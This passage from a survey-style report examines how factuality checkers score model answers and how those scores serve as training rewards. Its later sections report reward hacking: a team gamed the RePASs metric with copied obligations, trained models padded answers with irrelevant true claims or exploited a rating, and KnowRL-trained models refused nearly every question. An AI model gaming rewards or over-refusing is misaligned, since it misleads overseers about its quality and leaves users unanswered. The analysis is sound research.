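The contradiction rule rejects a claim only if it conflicts with something the judge knows or can see, so a plausible invention can pass. A vague claim can pass too. "A train from some time in the 1940s" is consistent with the fact that the locomotive dates from 1949, but it leaves out the exact year. A coverage check would catch this omission because it tests whether the claim includes the known facts.

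| Model | No contradiction | Coverage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 32.0% | 57.8% | 25.7% |

We calculate from these December 2025 figures that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on coverage alone in about 12% of its answers, on contradiction alone in 21%, and on both in 20%. For GPT-5, the shares were 21%, 16% and 20%. GPT-5 would score about 6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a contradiction check alone, but it scores about 3 points lower when coverage is also required, a gap within the margin of error.

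Human labels confirmed only about 63% of the contradictions the judge reported. "Covering the essential facts" may be less strict than it sounds, because the developers validated the coverage verdict with a threshold of 0.5, meant to ensure that an answer contains most of the facts.

An answer can also be complete in more than one way. A model asked which dishes use an ingredient might give a good answer by naming any two of a dozen. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Its lists of required facts can call for every item in a set, a minimum number of items, steps in the right order, or a relationship between two things. Fixed rules convert each list into checks, 15 on average. The checks fall into three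 tiers of importance, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the total score.

A judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The score for a tier is

`(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)`

where *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks with each mark, in that order. Suppose the footbridge page yields four checks in one tier: the opening year, the number of walkers, the six-month closure in 2019 and the cracks. The first footbridge answer gave the right year, gave 9,000 walkers instead of 4,000, mentioned only that the bridge "once closed for a while", and left out the cracks. If the judge accepts the vague closure as partly met, the score is (1 + 0.5 − 2)/(1 + 1 + 1 + 2) = −0.1. If the model had left out the number of walkers, it would have scored 1.5/4, or 0.375.

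The claim about a local engineer doesn't affect either result, because no check mentions a designer. GAMUT thus measures omission and contradiction but not most neutral claims, so it can't replace the support rule.

Under this formula, a correct detail earns 1 point, a vague version half a point, silence 0 and a wrong detail −2. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, stating the detail earns 3*p* − 2 points on average. That is better than silence when *p* is above about 67%, and better than a vague answer when *p* is above about 83%. The exact figures differ slightly because a contradiction also increases the denominator.

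| Model | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted | GAMUT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% | 5.1 |

Missing facts were far more common than contradicted ones for every model tested. If we passed every check that an answer didn't contradict, GPT-4o would score 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 95.9%, even though GPT-4o left out more than half of the required content. Some omissions occurred because the models failed to recognise the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7 and GPT-4o's to 56.5.

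Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave almost identical scores as judges, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on which of them grades the answers. The lists of what a complete answer should contain may be biased toward what Gemini models tend to write, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them before people revised them.

### How a combined score can go wrong

A score that combines support, contradiction and coverage in one number can still be exploited. RePASs is such a score, used for questions about financial regulations. In *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024) describe how it works and how they exploited it in a competition.

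RePASs compares an answer with the passages that the system retrieved. For each sentence of the answer, an NLI model finds the highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability across all the sentences in the passages. The averages of these values are *E* and *C*. Another model picks out the passages' *obligations*, meaning the sentences that require someone to do something, and *O* is the share of them that the answer covers. The published scores fit the formula

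`(E − C + O + 1) / 3`

This calculation doesn't include the question, so Chasandras and colleagues used the metric's own model to extract the obligations from the retrieved passages, then joined those sentences and submitted them as the answer.

| Answers | *E* | *C* | *O* | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations joined together | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
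| The team's best readable system | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4o baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |

A copied sentence entails itself, so *E* and *O* are both close to 1. Two other teams scored 0.973 and 0.971. Chasandras and colleagues suspect, but don't show, that these teams exploited the metric in a similar way.

The human experts covered every obligation and lost points mainly on contradiction. Their answers probably contradicted the rules less often than their scores imply, because taking the highest contradiction probability over many sentences produces false alarms, as in HallDetect. Rewording also seems to lower the score, which fell from 0.947 to 0.562 when the team had GPT-4o mini turn each obligation into part of an answer to the question.

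Each part of the score measures something reasonable, but none measures whether the text answers the question. FACTS Multimodal and GAMUT prevent this particular trick because people check or write the required facts for each question in advance, so a model can't find those facts by running the metric on its own search results. Copying long passages could still raise coverage on either benchmark, since neither deducts points for irrelevant text that contradicts nothing.

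### When every claim is true but the answer misleads

If a source supports every claim in an answer, it still supports the remaining claims after a model deletes some of them. But the deletion can change what a reader concludes from the rest.

One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples shows this happening by accident. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and added that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The conformal filter left only a short biography of Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician. The remaining sentences are accurate, but they don't tell the reader that other people share the name, and someone looking for the American football player might take this for a biography of him.

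Omission can also undermine a chain of reasoning. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) formally states Mohri and Hashimoto's criterion, under which an output is factual if the truth implies each of its claims separately. A proof can meet this criterion even after the step that justifies its conclusion has been removed.

Suppose a user asks whether the footbridge has ever had safety problems, and a model replies, "It opened in 1987 and carries about 4,000 walkers a day." The page supports both claims, so the reply passes both rules and could pass a citation check too. Most readers would take the reply to mean "no", but an inspector found cracks in 2019.

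A list of required facts catches this omission if its writer included the cracks. If the list came from a general description of the bridge, the cracks might count as background, and leaving them out would barely lower the reply's score. Checking the order of events helps with rearranged stories like those in MontageLie, but nothing is out of order here. AVERITEC's label for claims that mislead by leaving out context would fit this reply, but an annotator applying it has to look for what the reply omits as well as check what it states.

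A checker could also write out the conclusion a reader is likely to draw, "the bridge has had no safety problems", and check it as a separate claim. The page contradicts that claim, so even the contradiction rule would reject it. But it is hard to decide what an answer implies. Splitters like DnD already produce some claims that an answer never made, and a model asked to look for implications would probably produce more.

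## What models learn when each rule is the reward

Developers can use a checker's score as a training reward, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may then learn to raise the score without improving its answers, a problem called *reward hacking*.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often four or eight, and the checker scores them. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

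To keep the trained model close to the original, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. A larger β keeps the two models closer.

### When an extra claim pays

Suppose *s* of an answer's *n* claims are supported, and the model could add another claim with a probability *p* of support. If the reward is the share of supported claims, the expected reward changes from *s*/*n* to

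`(s + p) / (n + 1)`

which is higher only if *p* is greater than *s*/*n*. With 8 of 10 claims supported, adding a claim with a 70% chance of support lowers the expected reward from 80% to 79%. Adding a certain one raises it to 82%.

When the reward is the share of claims that are supported, the model can raise it by leaving out doubtful details or by adding obvious facts. An answer about a footbridge with 4 supported claims out of 10 scores 40%. Adding ten true statements about bridges in general would raise the score to 70%.

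The same calculation applies to the share of claims that the source doesn't contradict, except that *p* is now the chance of avoiding a contradiction. That chance is close to 100% for the invented engineer, so adding him usually raises the reward.

An all-or-nothing reward instead gives an answer 1 point if the source contradicts none of its claims and 0 otherwise. If each claim has an independent probability *q* of being contradicted, an answer with *n* claims passes with probability `(1 − q)ⁿ`. At a 10% risk per claim, an answer with 10 claims passes 35% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 12% of the time. Adding a claim never raises this probability, so padding doesn't help, but an empty answer always passes.

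| Reward | An extra claim raises the expected reward if |
|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | its chance of support is above the current share |
| Share of claims not contradicted | its chance of avoiding contradiction is above the current share |
| 1 point if no claim is contradicted | never |
| 1 point if every claim is supported | never |

Errors are not independent. A model that has confused two people will get many claims wrong in the same answer, so long answers pass more often than the formula predicts.

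An all-or-nothing reward is much harder to earn under the support rule. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims in GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles and contradicted 1.2%. If those rates applied independently to each claim, a ten-claim answer would pass 89% of the time under the contradiction rule and 2% of the time under the support rule. In a group of eight such answers, all eight would fail the support rule 83% of the time, so the model would learn nothing from most prompts.

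### A reward for answers without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tests the all-or-nothing contradiction reward on two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, the researchers ran a web search based on the WildChat response and stored up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search picked eight passages from these pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the whole answer against them in one pass. Qwen3-32B was instructed not to count missing information as a factual error.

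The researchers compared this reward with rewards based on the share of supported claims according to VeriScore and on a language model's rating of the answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of better and worse answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Long-form errors | Short-form errors | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
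|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| No contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Long-form errors are the share of unsupported claims in biographies and in answers about real people, places and things. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers an answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. The contradiction reward reduced long-form errors slightly more than VeriScore did, but the two rewards differed more on AlpacaEval, where scores fell by 12.5 points with VeriScore and by less than one point with the contradiction reward. On Qwen3-4B, long-form errors fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with the contradiction reward and to 46.9% with VeriScore.

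Training with the contradiction reward cut the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

This is surprising because the reward didn't penalize neutral claims, yet the trained model did much better under the support rule, which counts them as errors. One likely reason is that the model couldn't see the stored pages while writing. Since it didn't know which guesses a page would contradict, it had an incentive to avoid guessing in general. The researchers didn't count neutral claims separately, but with only 5.0 unsupported claims per biography, the model can't have been adding many uncheckable inventions. A model that reads the source before answering might behave differently, because it could see which subjects the source doesn't cover.

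The KL penalty helps explain why the correct claims survived. In theory, the ideal model under this kind of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

`(original probability) × exp(reward / β)`

Every passing answer gets a reward of 1, so all their probabilities grow by the same factor. Suppose the original model gives a detailed correct answer 20% of the time, a brief correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 70% of the time. With a small β, the wrong answer almost disappears and the other two rise to 67% and 33%, so the detailed answer is still twice as likely as the brief one. A graded reward would also favour some partly correct answers, including those with more filler, over others.

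Real training only approximates this ideal. With β at 0.001, the model learned to write very short answers with few errors, but they did worse on AlpacaEval. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 and the Qwen3-4B run used 0.003, so this test was presumably on the smaller model.

The stopping rule also helped preserve the models' abilities, because training ended if a model lost more than 10% on any of the ten ability tests. VeriScore training ended after 1,000 steps for this reason, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. More training might have lowered VeriScore's error rate further, but it probably would have reduced quality further too.

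### Learning to say "I don't know"

The contradiction reward gives "I don't know" a full point because that answer contradicts nothing. An attempted answer gets a point only if it passes the contradiction check, so the reward alone gives a model no reason to attempt a question it might get wrong.

After training, Qwen3-8B abstained much more often but still answered some questions. We can calculate the full breakdown from the published rates for PopQA (short questions about well-known and obscure subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

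| Test | Stage | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA | after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA | before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA | after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Most of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers, but some replaced correct ones. The model had not forgotten those facts. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training.

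The formula for the ideal model shows how this selectivity could arise. Suppose the original model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and is otherwise wrong. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the other proportions, the trained model will abstain 83% of the time. If the original model answers an easy question correctly 80% of the time and abstains 1% of the time, the trained model will answer it correctly 99% of the time. The original model must sometimes abstain for this to work, since training can only strengthen responses that the model already produces.

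Extra points for correct answers don't necessarily prevent excessive refusals. The KnowRL training method gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, an attempt earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, so refusing earns more whenever *p* is below two thirds.

Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL several times. In four runs, the model refused 97% to 100% of questions by the final fifth of training. In another run, which used a lower learning rate after preliminary training on example answers, refusals stayed near 0.2%. All the runs had the same incentive to refuse, so whether the model learned to refuse also depended on the training settings.

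They also tested the model that KnowRL's developers had released, using 500 questions from SimpleQA. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as the developers had reported. But the refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Separating the rule from the scale and the unit

The contradiction reward and VeriScore apply different rules, and they also score answers differently. The contradiction reward judges the whole answer and gives all or nothing, while VeriScore judges each claim and gives partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes three more rewards that help separate the effects of these differences.

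| Reward | Rule | Credit | What it judges | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | support | partial | claims | more general or less relevant |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | contradiction | partial | claims | less relevant but true |
| VeriScore with a cut-off at 0.5 | support | all or nothing | claims | worse overall quality |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | contradiction | partial | whole answer | written in styles the verifier favours |
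| No contradiction | contradiction | all or nothing | whole answer | shorter, with similar quality |

Conflict-only VeriScore is the clearest test of the contradiction rule because it changes only which claims pass. Using it as the reward lowered AlpacaEval scores because the model learned to add true but less relevant statements, so the contradiction rule didn't prevent reward hacking by itself. Judging the whole answer on a scale from 0 to 10 wasn't enough either, because the model exploited the rating.

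VeriScore with a cut-off gives an answer a full point if at least half of its claims are supported, and no points otherwise. A model can still get an answer over the cut-off by padding it with supported claims. If the model is instead trained to avoid every contradiction, adding correct statements can't make up for an error.

Unlike the tests above, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the support rule to the whole answer with an all-or-nothing reward. It tested this reward on Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B that the company DeepSeek had trained on reasoning. An answer earned 1 point if a language model judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training prompts came with documents, and for the other half the judge could rely on its own knowledge.

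In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The researchers added a penalty for answers too short to assess, but the final models still wrote less. On FACTS Grounding, where models answer from a supplied document, Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 46% to 86%, according to one judge. The average number of claims per answer fell from 9.7 to 4.6.

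We estimate that writing less accounts for a little over half of this improvement, assuming that claims fail independently and every answer has the average number of claims. Under those assumptions, the original model had about an 8% risk of error per claim. At the same risk, cutting the answer to 4.6 claims would have raised the pass rate from 46% to 69%. The rest of the increase, from 69% to 86%, would have come from making each claim more reliable.

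The answers also covered fewer of the relevant points listed for each question on FACTS Grounding, with coverage falling from 65% to 46%. The share of creative-writing comparisons that the model won fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. By contrast, the all-or-nothing contradiction reward slightly raised Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score, from 41.7 to 43.0. These results fit the idea that the support rule is more likely to make a model cautious, but the two studies used different prompts, tests and training settings. A direct comparison would change only the verifier's instructions.

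### Adding relevance and coverage to the reward

Developers can keep a reward based on the share of supported claims and add terms to discourage padding and omission. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used the following reward, where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims:

`F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR`

The first term is close to the share of supported claims. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero and slightly favours longer answers. If 70% of claims are supported, the term is 0.64 for 10 claims and 0.68 for 30. The second term rewards detail, with less credit for each additional fact. *R* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of the second term and *R*.

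The researchers added the relevance term because the model sometimes gave correct facts that didn't answer the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", for example, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained with different versions of the reward, and the resulting models were evaluated on six sets of questions. Win rates were calculated by having GPT-4o compare their answers with the original model's.

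| Reward | λ | μ | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

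Rewarding support alone did not reduce the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse because some facts were irrelevant. Rewarding detail made this problem worse. The second row thus has better factual scores than the fourth, even though its answers are less useful. Chen and colleagues chose the version that rewards support and relevance as their main model, so the published gains involved no separate reward for detail.

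The study of the contradiction reward describes its VeriScore baseline as the percentage of correct claims, with no relevance term. The drop in AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 resembles the low win rate in the "support only" row. This drop is evidence against rewarding support alone, but it doesn't show that the contradiction reward is better than rewarding support and relevance together.

Wang and colleagues rewarded coverage more directly. For each question, two language models listed the points that a full answer should include, and a third merged their lists. An answer could earn up to 80% of the coverage score from required points, and the rest from optional points only if it included every required point.

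The combined reward gave 50% of its weight to whether every sentence was supported, 40% to coverage and 10% to whether a judge preferred the answer over the original model's. A complete answer with one unsupported sentence therefore earned at least 0.4, instead of the 0 it would earn if support were the only criterion.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
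|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek model before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| Coverage only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |
| Combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

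Rewarding only coverage led both models to make more claims and include more of the required points, but fewer of their answers were fully supported. The combined reward improved support and coverage on both models. The DeepSeek model achieved this with slightly fewer claims than before, so better coverage doesn't always require longer answers. The same kinds of language models helped write the checklists and judge the results, which may have favoured the rewards that used them.

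Even a reward that balances support and coverage can miss something a developer cares about. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes training customer support agents with an F1 reward, which combines precision with coverage. In early runs, the agents almost stopped searching the company's knowledge base. The researchers added a bonus of up to 0.2 points for finding the relevant sections and multiplied it by the answer's precision, so unsupported statements reduced the bonus. This increased retrieval and slightly reduced hallucinations, but doubling the maximum bonus to 0.4 raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%.

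### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods, including the reward from Chen and colleagues and KnowRL. They reran each method on Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models on biographies, general instructions and two sets of short questions.

None of the methods improved substantially on the untrained model. The model that wrote one-sentence biographies had significantly higher precision after the researchers removed irrelevant claims, but its biographies had shrunk from 274 words to 3. The shortening happened during preliminary training on short answers, before the model received any reward. The reward from Chen and colleagues significantly raised F1 on biographies, by 0.017, again only with irrelevant claims removed.

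After the retraining, the share of supported claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general instructions, while the original study reported gains of about 20 points on both. This is weak evidence against that reward, because the retraining used 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated only a small set of added weights.

The model also guessed more often on SimpleQA. Its refusal rate fell from 81% to 41%, and the share of questions it answered wrongly rose from 15% to 53%. Nearly all of this change came from preliminary training on example answers, not from the reward.

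The retraining confirmed that the reward favors irrelevant facts. In a first run without the relevance term, the model was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It admitted that it knew nothing about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the support term, out of a maximum of 1. Restoring the relevance term made little difference because it could add at most 0.1 points and added only 0.03 on average. Answers with more filler still tended to score higher.

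Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% to 46% of the biographies from the methods that wrote full answers. We calculate from the average counts that such claims made up about 12% of the untrained model's supported claims in biographies, compared with 11% after training with the reward from Chen and colleagues. On general instructions, the share rose from 20% to 25% with training. The reward clearly favours filler, but this short training run didn't consistently produce more of it. The true amounts are probably lower, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of the claims that the automatic filter marked as irrelevant.

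Amatya and colleagues did not test the all-or-nothing contradiction reward. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used it and a VeriScore reward as baselines for their own method in *Only Say What You Know*. The table gives F1@K, averaged over five sets of questions and multiplied by 100.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Contradiction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
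| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards gave almost the same results on every model, and neither helped the two smaller Qwen models overall. Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies was 39.9 before training and 40.1 with the contradiction reward. This is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which the same model kept nearly all its correct claims about people and dropped three quarters of the unsupported ones. That should have raised F1 considerably.

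Luo and colleagues' own method did better, raising Qwen3-8B's average to 70.6. It trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to base its answer mainly on the reliable steps. The training labels come from VeriScore, so they follow the support rule. Answers became 63% shorter, but F1 still rose, which suggests that most of the claims the model dropped were unsupported. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than the baselines, so the training settings may partly explain the failure to reproduce the contradiction reward's gains. The original study had found that a small change in β could determine whether the model kept writing detailed answers or learned to write very short ones.
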